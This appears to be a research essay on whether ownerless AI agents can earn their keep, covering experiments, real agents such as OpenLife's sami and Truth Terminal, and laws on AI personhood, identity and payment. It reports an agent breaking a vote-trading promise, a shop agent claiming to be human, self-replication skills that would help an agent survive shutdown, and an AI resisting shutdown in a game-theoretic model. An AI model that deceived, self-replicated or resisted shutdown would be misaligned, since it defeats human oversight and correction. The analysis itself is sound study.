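In the 12 main worlds, the agents made 86 transfers, including 18 loans. Of these, 34 went to agents that couldn't afford the next day's charge, and 30 of the recipients were still running after that charge. Two of the worlds had no transfers.

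The agents also competed for access to the puzzles. In six of the worlds, the elected leader decided who could work on each puzzle. In the other six, a computer assigned the puzzles at random and the leader had only a title. Agents traded votes for access only where the leader had real power. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for its support, won the election, gave the puzzles to other agents and later admitted breaking the promise. Leaders with real power made access and energy more unequal, but work went unassigned on fewer days under them.

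Changing the rules affected the agents more than changing the wording of their instructions. When Zhang and Shang removed the instruction to survive from four more worlds, agents helped each other about as often as before. When running out of energy no longer stopped an agent, the number of transfers fell from 41 to 1. In a separate world with no puzzles, the agents talked and held elections but transferred nothing, though a single world is weak evidence.

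These agents fell far short of supporting themselves. In the 12 main worlds, they solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units, while their 18,349 model calls and 791 agent-days would have cost about 3,840 units at the stated rates. Their work covered roughly a quarter of their running costs, and their starting balances paid for most of the rest.

More work was available, but the agents couldn't do it. Six agents together spent about 29 units a day, so solving the hardest puzzle every day would have kept all six running. The average reward for a solved puzzle was 15 units, so nearly all the puzzles they solved were the easiest ones.

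Loans from other agents could partly replace the investors that an ownerless agent lacks, but they add no money to the group as a whole. The 86 transfers moved about 135 units between agents, which couldn't save groups that spent four times what they earned.

The experiment has serious limits as a guide to real markets. Zhang and Shang set both the price of energy and the rewards, so the shortfall is little evidence of what real agents would earn. The reward for a puzzle stays the same however many agents can solve it, and no outside company offers to solve it for less. The models had also learnt from human writing full of loans, elections and broken promises, and the simulation gave them the tools to act these out. The experiment is better evidence of how agents might treat each other when resources are short than of whether they could stay in business.

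### Skills needed for self-replication

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models on separate skills they would need to copy themselves to other computers. It reported that their success rate in controlled settings rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years. The institute cautions that these results don't show that a model could copy itself in real conditions.

One reason for caution is that an agent would have to combine the skills to copy itself. If copying took five independent steps and an agent had a 60% chance of completing each, with no retries, it would complete all five only about 8% of the time. Real hosts also look for abuse and can block suspicious customers. But the rise is large, and models could fail much less often if they improved at the same pace for another year or two.

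These skills would help an agent to survive a shutdown, but not to find customers or pay for its copies.

### An experiment that would compare them directly

None of these tests makes an ownerless agent compete with a company's service for the same customers.

| Test | Source of income | Running costs subtracted? | Competing sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Freelancers' original fees | Not from dollars earned; autoflation includes only the cost of successful attempts | None |
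| Vending-Bench, original version | Simulated customers | The daily fee, but not the model's tokens | None; a later version adds other agents |
| Zhang and Shang | Fixed rewards for puzzles | Yes, at rates the researchers chose | Other agents, which compete for access but not on price |
| UK AI Security Institute | None | No | None |

A direct test could compare four types of seller, all running the same open-weight model and agent software. Two types would have an owner and two would not. In each pair, one would buy hosted inference and the other would rent a private machine. This would separate the effect of who controls the agent from the effect of where its model runs, which a contest between a company and a lone agent would mix.

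Each ownerless agent would receive a fixed sum, such as $5,000, and no further money or advice. The researchers could stop it for safety reasons but could not direct its work. Owners could add money, repair faults and check work before delivery, but the time they spent would count as a cost. All sellers would pay their real bills.

The customers should be people who need the work and keep any money they don't spend. Some jobs should be easy to check, such as a short program with automatic tests, and others should need an expert to check them. The researchers could tell half the customers which sellers were owned by a person or company. If those customers paid these sellers more than the other half did, the difference would measure how much they valued having someone to hold responsible.

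The number of sellers would stay fixed in half of the markets, while in the other half anyone could start a new seller, including a copy of a profitable one. If ownerless agents made money in the closed markets and went bankrupt in the open ones, that would be strong evidence for the free-entry argument. If they survived in both, the argument would need a better explanation of what protects them.

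The experiment would need many separate markets, because sellers in the same market affect each other's prices. Zhang and Shang likewise treated each world, rather than each agent or transfer, as one observation. The experiment should also last long enough to include at least one major model release, since an agent may fail because it can't adapt when its competitors get a better model.

The main result would be how much money each seller had left after all its costs, including those of failed attempts. Qu and colleagues find that current benchmarks lack this measure. The researchers should also record how long each seller lasted, how far prices exceeded costs, how long customers spent checking the work, and how often sellers cheated. People would have to judge the quality of the work, because the AI judge badly overrated newer models.

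A cheaper version could reuse the Remote Labor Index. Sellers would see a brief, offer a price and pay for their own attempt, and the winning bidder would be paid only if human judges accepted the work. Three people could judge one attempt at each of the 240 projects in about 137 hours in total, based on the benchmark's average of 11.4 minutes per evaluation. This version couldn't test whether customers trust or return to a seller, but it would show whether an agent could still cover the cost of its failed attempts after competitors had bid down the price.

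## What agents with their own money have done in practice

Since 2024, people have released AI agents that hold real money and use it to pay bills. Their records can show whether agents have begun to support themselves, but not whether they would outcompete a company's service, because nobody has yet compared the two on equal terms. To tell whether an agent supports itself, a reader needs to know where its starting money came from, what customers paid it for, whose computers ran its model, and whether its income covered its costs without human help.

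### An agent that stops when it cannot pay

Conway Research's *Automaton* is open-source software for an agent that has to buy its own computing. On its first run, the program creates a wallet on Ethereum, a public blockchain, and uses it to open an account with Conway. The person who starts the program, called the creator, writes a "genesis prompt" with the agent's first instructions. The agent then repeats a cycle of thinking, acting and observing the results. A background program keeps checking the agent's balance while this cycle is paused.

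The agent buys credits with USDC, a cryptocurrency designed to stay worth one US dollar. Each purchase can be between $5 and $2,500, according to release notes from Conway Research. The credits pay for a server and for inference from models such as Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Kimi K2.5. The agent's behaviour depends on which of four "survival tiers" its credit balance falls in.

- Normal: it uses a leading model and runs its scheduled checks often.
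- Low compute: it switches to a cheaper model, checks less often and drops tasks it can do without.
- Critical: it uses as little inference as possible and looks for any source of income.
- Dead: the balance is zero and the agent stops.

An Automaton that does well can rent another server, fund a new wallet and start a child agent there. Every Automaton has three fixed laws, which forbid harm and deception and require it to earn its living honestly. COAI Research's *When AI Earns Its Own Existence* objects that an agent badly short of income has the most reason to interpret such laws in its own favour, though it cites no Automaton that has done so. Automatons that obey the laws cannot make money from crime, which may be the most promising niche for an agent without an owner.

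Conway's documentation doesn't report what any Automaton has earned. Tiphis's *Surviving as an AI Agent* is the fullest account of an agent running on Conway's servers. It is a diary that an agent named Fortune Cat supposedly wrote after more than 230 hours there. All its figures are self-reported, including the agent's remaining credit of about $7.61. The diary ends by asking for tips. It lists tips for articles, paid tools and research services as revenue models that work, but gives no earnings for any of them.

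Fortune Cat also reports starting 371 child agents, none of which are still running. They were temporary workers on tasks of up to four hours, so this is little evidence about whether a child agent could support itself.

According to the diary, switching to a smaller model cuts inference costs by about 90%. This lowers the cost per finished job only if the smaller model succeeds more than a tenth as often as the larger one. It may not do so on difficult work, and an Automaton that drops to a lower tier would then be less able to earn enough to return to the higher one.

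The creator can also add money to an Automaton's wallet with a typed command, so one that has run for months may have been funded by its creator and had no customers. Even with money in its wallet, an agent on Conway's servers loses its server and its models if Conway refuses its payments. Conway's local mode runs the program elsewhere, but somebody then has to provide the machine. Qu and colleagues place agents with this kind of dependence at Level 2, where an agent controls its money but one company can still stop it.

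### Six agents with $600 each

A story that circulated in 2026 seemed to show an agent supporting itself. According to Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later*, a Japanese team gave six agents $600 each and left them to run on their own. Five ran out of money, while the sixth, sami, earned enough to keep running by freelancing and selling books. Enterprise DNA warned that its only source was a single thread on X.

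The research paper behind the story, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), contradicts it. The paper reports that none of the six agents earned enough to keep going before its $600 ran out. On 9 May, the team began giving the agents $15 a day. By mid-June, when the team's record ends, sami had been running on this allowance for about five weeks. Some agents may have stopped since then.

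Sami made its first sale on day 85, when a stranger paid $5 for a book of its essays. Sami cost $15 a day to run, so the sale covered eight hours of operation.

In *I'm an AI Agent With a $600 Budget* (sami openlife, 2026), the agent reports spending $12 to $15 a day on model calls and earning nothing in its first four days. It published 14 articles on one site, which drew 35 views in total. It submitted code for four bounties, worth $375 in total, to a project that then disappeared from GitHub, the code-sharing site. It made four bids of about $30 each on a marketplace for agents, where each job had attracted between 16 and 29 competing bids.

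If every bidder has the same chance of winning, a $30 bid is worth about $1.76 on average against 16 rivals and $1 against 29. Sami would have needed 7 to 15 such bids a day to cover its model calls, even if doing the jobs it won cost nothing more. Crowding like this is expected under the free-entry argument, but the bid counts come from only four jobs.

*Week 1* (sami openlife, 2026) reported that sami had $499 left after a week and still no income. At that rate the $600 would have lasted until about 8 May, the day before the allowance began. Early on, the researchers had set sami to wake every five minutes, and it spent most of its daily budget on waking up, finding nothing to do and going back to sleep.

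The researchers also stayed involved. They created accounts, repaired faults and built features that the agents asked for, though they mostly left the agents to decide how to spend their days. In *I'm an AI Agent Who Submitted 4 Bounty PRs in One Night* (sami openlife), the agent says that its human gave it access to GitHub and told it to "go make money". When GitHub banned its account a few days later, one collaborator set up a replacement code server and another gave it a rented machine. An agent without an owner would have had to find and pay for both.

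Masumori and colleagues attribute the shortfall to software that wasn't yet good enough for sustained, self-directed work and to the lack of ways for agents to earn money on the internet, where they found almost none. The second cause seems overstated, since some marketplaces let sami bid. Buyers may have had no reason to choose it over the other bidders.

The first cause has better support. The platform's standard instructions told the agents not to pursue self-preservation or acquire resources. When the team removed those instructions in late April, the agents started many more activities on their own, but their income didn't rise accordingly. Masumori and colleagues observe that a model that solves assigned problems well is much worse at finding problems whose solution would keep it running. The start-up plan in the forum model requires agents to find such problems.

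Sami did find readers when it wrote about being an AI. Its essay about repeatedly losing its memory drew more than 200 views, while its news summaries drew at most three each. The book it sold was also about being an AI. A few early agents can probably sell their own stories, but readers are unlikely to pay for thousands of similar ones.

### Money from tokens and attention

Truth Terminal became the best-known example of a rich AI agent without doing any work for customers. Andy Ayrey, an artist in New Zealand, released it on X in 2024 to post jokes and existential musings. The journalist Burt Helm recounts that it had a few dozen followers until the investor Marc Andreessen began to chat with it that summer and gave it $50,000 in bitcoin. Andreessen later described the money as an unconditional research grant, according to Coinspeaker's *Autonomous AI Bot ‘Truth Terminal’ Made Over $500K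 from $20K Investment*.

Somebody else then created GOAT, a meme coin (a cryptocurrency whose price depends mostly on how much attention it gets). Truth Terminal promoted the coin and its price soared. According to IQ.wiki, a cryptocurrency encyclopedia, the agent's holdings are worth more than $832,000 and include 1.93 million GOAT tokens.

That figure is a valuation, not income. Selling nearly two million tokens would have pushed their price down, and buyers hoped to resell them. Truth Terminal wasn't independent of its maker. IQ.wiki quotes Ayrey saying he managed the wallet and would transfer it to a legal entity. Protos' *Marc Andreessen gave an AI agent $50,000 of bitcoin* (2024) reports that Ayrey described the agent as semi-autonomous and often reliant on human judgement.

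Spore.fun made its agents' survival depend on the same source of money. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) studied the project, which the developer Marvin Tong and the Phala Network team launched in December 2024. Each agent creates its own meme coin at birth, pays for its computing with the proceeds and posts on X to attract buyers. If its tokens reach a total market value of $500,000, the agent may produce children with slightly altered settings. If they don't reach it within a set time, such as 14 days, the agent deletes itself.

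The first agent had 13 descendants over four further generations. By 18 May 2025 only the original was still running, with about $114,000 in its wallet. At many launches, "snipers" (traders and bots that watched the agents' public wallets) bought up the new coin as soon as it appeared, which left the new agent with little money. Successive patches changed how the agents launched their coins. If human developers wrote these patches, as seems likely, a population of agents without owners would have had to solve the problem itself or die out sooner.

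The surviving agent's wallet would last nearly 21 years at OpenLife's allowance of $15 a day, provided the money held its value. An agent that starts with a windfall can therefore outlast its competitors even if it is bad at its work. People who launch agents as experiments could provide the windfall, but few agents can rely on one, because speculators' attention is limited and moves on quickly. The 13 descendants failed despite having the same design as the original and a famous parent.

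Trading is another way to earn without finding clients, and there are records of whole populations of agents doing it. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (2026) covers 3,505 agents that traded real cryptocurrency for 21 days in early 2026. Users supplied the money, and all the agents ran on the same open-weight model, Qwen3-235B. The agents couldn't predict price movements well enough to profit from them. A second group, which mostly traded pretend money at live prices from June to August, lost money and did worse than a benchmark for retail traders.

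The first fleet called its model 7.5 million times, or about 100 times per agent per day. If each call cost one cent (a hypothetical price), an agent with $100 would have to gain 1% a day to pay for its inference, before trading fees. The amount of blockchain activity from AI agents is poor evidence that they are thriving, since an agent that loses money on every trade adds as much activity as one that profits.

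### Shops and freelancers with owners

The agent with the best record of selling useful goods belongs to a company. In 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, with a refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for payment. The agent, which they named Claudius, chose the stock, found wholesalers, set the prices and talked to customers. Under its instructions, quoted in Willison's *Project Vend*, it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. VendingMarketWatch's *Can AI run a successful vending business?* reports that people restocked the shelves.

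Claudius lost money. Anthropic says that employees talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss, and that it once claimed to be a human wearing a blue blazer. For the second phase, the two companies gave it a newer model and customer-tracking software, and set up machines in New York and London. They also added a second AI agent, "Seymour Cash", as its chief executive. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways by half, although Seymour Cash was only a mixed success.

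Anthropic's *Project Vend* reports that weeks with a negative profit margin became rare as the second phase went on. Many things changed at once and the two phases overlapped, so the figures don't show how much of the improvement came from the better model. A positive margin doesn't mean that the agent could have supported itself, because a shop with no company behind it would also have to pay for tokens at the market price, workers to restock it, and engineers to fix its faults.

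The first phase may be the more useful evidence about ownerless agents. Anthropic could accept the losses, study them and rebuild the system. An ownerless agent with the same results would have used up its savings, and nobody would have had a reason to give it better software and three more machines.

Agents with owners have also tried freelance work. Source Labs' *96 Hours of Autonomous Bounty Hunting* (2026) claims that an agent earned $800 in four days by fixing open-source software for bounties. The claim comes from the agent's owner and is unverified. If it is true, the agent did far better than sami at the same kind of work. One difference is that it used its owner's GitHub account, while sami used a two-day-old account that GitHub soon banned. An owner's reputation may therefore help an agent more than having its own money.

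Other owned agents did no better than sami. *Autonomous Agents Under Economic Constraint* (@BuzzMrtiktook, @KrazKlaw and colleagues, 2026) is a report that six agents supposedly wrote about themselves, with no outside check. The two agents that gave revenue figures had earned nothing. One started with no money and offered status reports at a cent each over a free connection that crashed 14 times in a week. It needed a reliable server to earn much, but had no money to pay for one.

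The other agent had £500. After 24 days it had listed 85 potential clients but contacted none of them, because a person called David had yet to approve its emails. Gwern's argument is that this kind of delay occurs when a human has to approve each step. But the approval requirement may also have prevented the agent from sending bad emails, and the report doesn't cover whether any of the businesses would have become clients.

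### Customers of the companies they compete with

Most of these agents rent their models from the industry that they would have to outcompete.

| Case | Starting money | What people paid for | Who ran the model | Did income cover costs without help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automaton | A creator, or a parent agent | No sales in the documentation or the diary | AI companies, through Conway Cloud | No evidence that it did |
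| OpenLife | $600 each from researchers, then $15 a day | One $5 book by mid-June 2026 | AI companies for five agents; a local model for the sixth | No |
| Spore.fun | Sales of each agent's own meme coin | Coins that buyers hoped would rise in price | A network of rented, sealed machines | The original was still running in May 2025; its 13 descendants had failed |
| Project Vend | Anthropic | Snacks and other goods | Anthropic | Most later weeks were profitable, with human help |

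OpenLife's agents used Claude, Gemini and GPT models, except nyx, which ran on a local copy of Google's small Gemma model. Nyx didn't cover its costs either, but the paper doesn't report each agent's finances separately, so we can't tell whether running its own model saved it money. Spore.fun is a clearer exception, since its agents ran their models on Phala's sealed hardware. They paid for this with speculators' money, so the project doesn't show that an agent could afford this by doing ordinary work.

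Hosted inference suits agents that are idle most of the time. Sami's $600 would have lasted about six weeks with hosted inference. The same money would have paid for about 21 hours of the private DeepSeek-V3 set-up that Erdil priced at $28 an hour, though a smaller model would have cost less.

An agent that uses an open-weight model can still depend on a supplier. For example, an Automaton that uses the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 through Conway Cloud is a customer of a hosting company.

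### The failures that nobody reports

An agent that runs out of money usually stops posting, and its owner has little reason to write about it. Successes are therefore more likely to appear online, so published cases can make success look much more common than it is. Suppose people launch 1,000 agents and ten make a profit. If all ten successes become public but only one failure in a hundred does, readers will see ten successes and about ten failures. They might conclude that half of all agents succeed, when the true rate is 1%.

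Retelling makes this worse. The OpenLife paper describes six agents on an allowance, but in Enterprise DNA's article, five agents died and one survived on its own.

Public accounts can also be biased towards failures. A profitable agent has reason to keep quiet because publicity attracts imitators, and more so if its money comes from crime. Failing agents may publicise their troubles to attract tips from sympathetic readers, as sami and Fortune Cat did. The lack of a well-documented success is therefore weak evidence that none exists, though it is evidence against success being common.

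Records that include every agent on a platform avoid much of the problem. Ye et al. (2026) studied EvoMap, a network where agents publish material for other agents to reuse. Of the 1.5 million items published by 128,000 agents, 98% had never been reused. That leaves about 30,000 reused items, so at most a quarter of the agents can have published anything that another agent used. Reuse isn't the same as a sale, and these agents didn't need sales to survive, but the figures show how much of what agents produce goes unused when anyone can join.

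A host such as Conway could publish comparable figures for agents that pay their own bills, including how many start each month, how many stop and how much they spend. To show how many agents support themselves, the host would also have to identify deposits from their creators. Public blockchains show the payments into a known wallet, but not whether the money came from a customer or from the agent's creator.

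## Access to markets through law, identity and payment

When GitHub banned the agent sami's account, two human collaborators replaced what it had lost. Without such helpers, an agent with a good model and low costs could still be unable to sell, because most markets are open only to people and companies. A company can sign a contract, open a bank account, sue a client who doesn't pay and be held liable in court for harm, but an unowned agent can do almost none of this.

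Gaps in access to law, identity and payment cost an unowned agent money. If a client thinks that one in ten such agents will take payment in advance and deliver nothing, the client will pay at most $90 for work worth $100. If the client pays afterwards, the agent bears the risk instead, because it can't sue over an unpaid bill.

### Who is liable for an agent's acts

Someone harmed by an AI system has to find a person or company to sue. Qu and colleagues report that liability typically falls on the developer, deployer or operator. They cite a 2025 ruling in which a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against a chatbot's developers after a teenager's suicide. *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026), a commentary in AI Frontiers, adds that US law hasn't settled whether AI is a product, a service, a platform or something else.

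*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) explains that vague instructions make liability harder to assign. Few legal systems hold people responsible for acts they could neither foresee nor prevent. A person represented by a human agent is usually liable only for acts within the agent's actual or apparent authority. If a deployer tells an AI agent to "go make $1 million" and it commits fraud, the deployer can argue that fraud was outside the agent's authority. This argument is easier to make once the agent has rewritten its code and started copies of itself, and an anonymous deployer may never have to make it.

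An unowned agent gains some advantage from this gap because its prices don't have to cover insurance or damages. But its customers and bystanders bear the risk, and customers who notice this will pay less.

### State bans on AI personhood

Several US states have passed laws to stop courts from ever recognising an AI system as a legal person, meaning an entity that can hold rights and duties. According to AI Frontiers, lawmakers have introduced such bills in 12 states since 2022, and four states have passed them.

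| State | Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | HB 720 | Law since 2022 | Denies legal personhood to AI, animals, inanimate objects and environmental entities |
| North Dakota | Exclusion law | Law since 2023 | Denies AI legal personhood |
| Utah | Exclusion law | Law since 2024 | Denies AI legal personhood |
| Tennessee | SB 837 | Law since 2026 | Excludes AI from the definition of legal personhood |
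| Oklahoma | HB 3546 | Proposed in January 2026 | Would deny AI personhood |
| Missouri | HB 1769 | Pending in June 2026 | Would exclude AI from the definition of "person" and declare it non-sentient |
| Ohio | HB 469 | Pending in June 2026 | Would also bar AI from owning property, managing bank accounts and serving as a company executive |
| Wisconsin | AB 959 | Not enacted | Would have denied AI all legal rights and responsibilities |

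The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) also lists pending bills in South Carolina and Washington and reports that Oklahoma's House passed its bill by 94 votes to 2 in March. It still listed Tennessee's bill as pending in late June, but AI Law Wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it in April.

Sponsors of bills against AI personhood often want to keep companies from blaming their software for harm. In Public Radio Tulsa's *Oklahoma lawmaker proposes bill to prohibit AI from reaching personhood status* (2026), Representative Cody Maynard gives the example of a company that blames a self-driving car's AI for a crash. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* reports that Ohio's bill would hold the human owners or developers responsible for harm. If an agent had no owner,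 the developer could be the only one left to hold responsible, and a court would have to decide whether "developer" means whoever wrote the agent or the company that trained its model.

These laws change little for now, because AI systems had no legal rights to begin with. The definition in *HB 1769 -- Artificial Intelligence*, the Missouri House of Representatives' summary of the bill, would keep an agent from being a "person" under state law. But an agent that held the key to a cryptocurrency wallet could still spend the money in it, even with no legal right to own that money.

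### Companies as a substitute for personhood

A company is already a legal person, so an agent might run one that owns the money. Truth Terminal's maker has said he would transfer its wallet to a legal entity. AI Frontiers points out that the exclusion laws leave open whether a non-person can run a corporation.

Xu (2026), in *The Agent Economy*, objects that shell companies and trusts still depend on human directors or beneficiaries. Delaware, where many large US companies are registered, supports this objection by requiring every director of a corporation to be a natural person. A Delaware limited liability company is more flexible, because its members can write an operating agreement that commits the managers to follow a program's decisions. But it normally dissolves when it has no members left. Two such companies could try to avoid this rule by owning each other, though a court might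 reject the arrangement.

The legally safest arrangement is therefore for the agent to make the decisions and a human to sign. This gives the agent a bank account and enforceable contracts, but the human can usually take the money or dismiss the agent, so the agent is economically autonomous only as long as the human doesn't intervene.

### Payment systems and identity checks

x402, a payment system that the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced in 2025, lets a program with a funded wallet buy a service without having an account with the seller. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a response code that the web's designers reserved for future use. The program requests a service, the server replies with a price, and the program repeats its request with a signed payment attached. The seller cannot tell from this exchange whether a person controls the wallet, although sellers and payment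 processors can add their own checks.

In Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), as launched in 2025, a person authorises an agent's purchases by signing a "mandate", a tamper-evident record of what the agent may buy. A user who is present approves the particular purchase, while one who will be absent signs limits in advance, such as a maximum price. The seller and the payment company can then check the purchase against the mandate.

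Qu and colleagues cite x402 and AP2 as examples of payment without human involvement. This is true of x402, but AP2 needs a person to sign a mandate, even if they leave before the purchase. An unowned agent has nobody to sign one. If shops came to require mandates, AP2 would make purchases easier for owned agents and harder for unowned ones.

Conventional payment systems exclude unowned agents before they can make a sale, because banks ask for a passport or similar document and card networks require a business to have a legal registration and a tax number. Xu adds that processors charge about $0.30 per payment plus a percentage, which rules out sales worth a fraction of a cent. The fixed fee matters much less for ordinary work, since it is 30% of a $1 sale but 0.3% of a $100 job, so the identity check is the main obstacle for a freelance agent.

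*Beyond the Sum* (Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino, 2025) follows an imaginary entrepreneur, Sam, who turns a sales dashboard into an online business. To register a domain name, he creates an account, enters a credit card and types in a code sent to his phone. To rent servers, he gives business and payment details again. Even services that programs can use directly require him to open an account by hand first. Montes Sanabria and Alvarez Vecino work for a payments start-up, so they have a commercial interest in presenting these steps as a problem, but the steps will be familiar to anyone who has started a website.

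Most of these checks happen only once, so a person can pass them and then give the agent the passwords, as OpenLife's researchers did. An agent could also pay a stranger to pass them. Qu and colleagues mention RentaHuman, a platform where agents hire people for physical tasks, and a similar market could supply people to open accounts. But the person who opened an account can often reclaim it, and may be liable for what the agent does with it.

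Some suppliers have looser identity or payment requirements. OpenRouter, which resells access to many language models, accepts cryptocurrency, as do some cloud companies. Clients and freelance platforms usually want to know who they are dealing with, so an agent can often buy what it needs more easily than it can sell its work.

### Registration and limited personality

In Hyperdimensional, Ball proposes to register unowned agents and let the lawful ones trade. Each agent would have a permanent identifier, like a US Social Security number. An agent that broke the law would be blacklisted, lose access to legitimate markets and have its assets frozen. Agents that act for a person would have an identifier traceable to that person.

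Ball would preserve anonymous speech but not anonymous access to large amounts of cloud computing. He would also restrict unowned agents' purchases of property and their control of physical equipment, because he doesn't want them to buy and demolish the houses on his street.

He argues against a complete ban, saying it would leave agents with no income except crime, and compares it to the War on Drugs. The comparison is weak on the demand side because drug users had no legal supplier, whereas someone who needs bookkeeping can hire a company, so a ban would create little illicit demand for bookkeeping by agents. It is stronger on the supply side because existing agents would still have bills to pay.

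But registration draws an agent away from crime only if lawful work pays well enough. Ball expects online gig work to pay no more than subsistence, so the effect of registration depends largely on whether agents can find better-paid lawful work. If an agent could earn $15 a day honestly and $100 a day from fraud, the register would deter it only if committing fraud put it at high risk of losing its money or its access to computing.

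A blacklisted agent could also start a copy under a new name. Ball suggests attaching identifiers to a model or model family, so that serious crimes by some agents would exclude all unowned agents that use the same model, whatever their names. But this would exclude honest agents too, and an agent that buys hosted inference could switch models. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) offer another approach, modelled on corporate liability, in which the law holds a coordinated group of agents responsible as a single entity. Investigators would still have to prove that the copies belonged to the same group.

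Qu and colleagues consider giving agents a limited legal personality for practical reasons, without human-like rights. People could sue an agent, courts could fine or restrain it, and the law could require it to carry insurance or post a bond. They warn that full personhood could let people profit from an agent while escaping blame for the harm it does. They would therefore let courts freeze or seize the agent's funds while keeping people liable if they materially helped to deploy it or benefited from it.

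Whether an agent's money can be seized depends on which currency it holds. Qu and colleagues note that nobody can disable a cryptocurrency wallet through the network's own rules. However, the company that issues USDC can freeze coins at a particular address, while no company can do this with bitcoin. An agent that expects seizure would presumably keep its savings in bitcoin, so a bond held by someone else protects victims better than a right to seize the wallet.

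Hadfield and Koh treat identity as the foundation of the institutions that an economy of agents would need. In ancient Athens, only registered citizens could own land or use the courts to enforce contracts. Modern companies must register before they can sue or be sued, which makes others willing to sign contracts with them. Hadfield and Koh see two options for agents. A registered human could be legally responsible for everything an agent does, although the law limits liability for unforeseeable acts. Or the agent could become a legal person with assets that a court can seize.

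They also ask how long a bad record should last. A permanent blacklist punishes an agent forever for what may have been an accident, but if an agent can erase or falsify its record, future clients have no reason to trust it. For work such as law or finance, they suggest licences like those human professionals hold, which would require particular training and testing.

### Identities that depend on no operator

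Advocates of blockchain-based agents argue that an agent needs neither a government's permission nor a human sponsor. In Xu's design, an agent generates a pair of cryptographic keys and uses them as its identity from the moment it starts. Others can add signed statements about its work, including complaints, and the agent can stake its reputation in place of collateral.

Smart contracts, programs that run on a blockchain, would replace the courts. A client deposits the payment in the contract, and the agent submits proof that it has done the work. The contract checks the proof and releases the money, so neither party has to trust the other.

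Smart contracts work when a program can check the result, such as a calculation. They don't work for a legal letter or a logo, because someone has to judge whether the work is good, and both sides have to trust that judge. Smart contracts would therefore help agents most with easily checked work, where the supplier with the cheapest computing tends to win anyway.

Reputation also gives clients little security when agents can create new identities for free. An agent whose record is worth $500 in future business has little reason to return a $1,000 deposit, since it can keep the money and start again under new keys. Clients who understand this will trust only agents with long records. New agents then have to work at low prices for months to build one, and many could run out of money before they do. An agent launched by a company can use the company's reputation from the first day.

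### Markets partly sealed off from the human economy

Tomašev and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, worry that agents trading at high speed could cause a crash that spreads to the rest of the economy. They cite the "flash crash" of 2010, which they attribute to interactions between automated trading programs. They propose "sandbox economies", markets where agents trade mainly with each other behind a boundary that regulators can adjust. One way to create the boundary is to give agents a separate currency and control its exchange for ordinary money.

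They don't want to cut the agent market off from people completely, because it would be useless without human customers. They expect a highly open agent economy to emerge by default, since closing it would take cooperation that no single company or government can impose.

For an unowned agent, the exchange rules would matter more than the currency. If it could buy computing with agent money, it could survive inside the sandbox by working for other agents. But most of those agents' income would ultimately have to come from humans, so the office that converts human money into agent money could control how much unowned agents earn as a group.

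Tomašev and colleagues propose that agents carry credentials signed by a trusted issuer, such as a marketplace that confirms a seller's completed jobs. They also raise the possibility of making trade with unregistered agents illegal. Such a ban would put pressure on customers, who are easier to find and punish than agents, so it could hurt an unregistered agent's business more than fining the agent would.

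### Economic rights for the sake of human safety

Companies can already make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims, which are lawsuits over harm. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) argues for giving the same rights to future AIs with at least human-level abilities, on the grounds that this would make violent conflict between humans and AIs less likely.

They begin with a prisoner's dilemma. A company that finds its AI pursuing the wrong goals will want to shut it down or reprogram it, and the AI will want to resist. Each side does better by striking first, although both would prefer peace. The table illustrates this with invented payoffs, listing the humans' payoff first in each pair.

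| | AI stays peaceful | AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Humans stay peaceful | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Humans attack | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, getting 5 rather than 3 if the other stays peaceful and 1 rather than 0 if the other attacks. Suppose that contracts let the two sides trade for as long as both stay peaceful, and that trade is worth 0.5 a year to each. If they trade for more than four years, peace is worth more than 5 to each side, so a side that expects peace has no reason to attack. A side that expects an attack should still attack, so in this example trade makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it.

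Salib and Goldstein reject two simpler policies, threatening AIs with punishment and giving them a right not to be shut down. Threats add little if AIs already expect to be shut down. The right would make one side better off only at the other's expense, and humans can't credibly promise to respect it as AIs become more powerful. They also argue that humans will have something to sell for longer than many people expect, because even an AI that is better at everything may gain by leaving some tasks to people.

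The safety argument for the rights Salib and Goldstein propose depends on how much humans and AIs gain from trading with each other, and competition could make those gains small. If companies sell the same services from AIs they control, humans lose little by refusing to trade with an unowned AI, and the unowned AI earns little from trading with them. But the proposed rights would also apply to AIs that companies now own. If those AIs could choose their own customers, the controlled services that undercut unowned agents might become much rarer. The safety argument is therefore stronger for rights that cover the most capable AIs generally than for rights limited to a few agents already outside anyone's control.

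AI Frontiers warns that a powerful AI could instead use property and contracts to accumulate wealth and political influence at everyone else's expense. It might do this without rights, but enforceable contracts would presumably make it easier.

### Whether access makes agents competitive or only visible

Legal access removes a cost that companies don't face, so by itself it can at best make an agent as competitive as they are. In the forum model, the pair of agents breaks even at about $1,220 for a 40-hour job. If the pair had to give a human 10% of its income for the use of an identity, its break-even price would rise to about $1,360. Registration could bring that price back to $1,220, which is also the break-even price for a company running the same AI model and checker.

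Registration also costs money, and the cost per job would be highest for small agents. If the law required a $10,000 bond and borrowing that sum cost 10% a year, the forum pair, with about 720 deliveries a year, would pay $1.39 per delivery. An agent that did one $30 job a week would pay about $19 per job. An agent with sami's $600 would probably find no lender.

An unowned agent can sometimes undercut a company by skipping checks that the law requires of the company. It could lose this advantage once it registers and takes out insurance, because it is then visible to regulators and insurers, who can demand the same checks from it.

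Access would help agents most in markets where they can't sell at all today. Clients who need someone they can sue if the work goes wrong won't hire an unregistered agent at any price, but they might hire one with a licence and a bond. That would open better-paid markets where failure is expensive, such as accounting. But companies already serve those markets, and they have longer track records and more money to pay claims. Registration therefore seems likely to make unowned agents much more visible but only somewhat more competitive.

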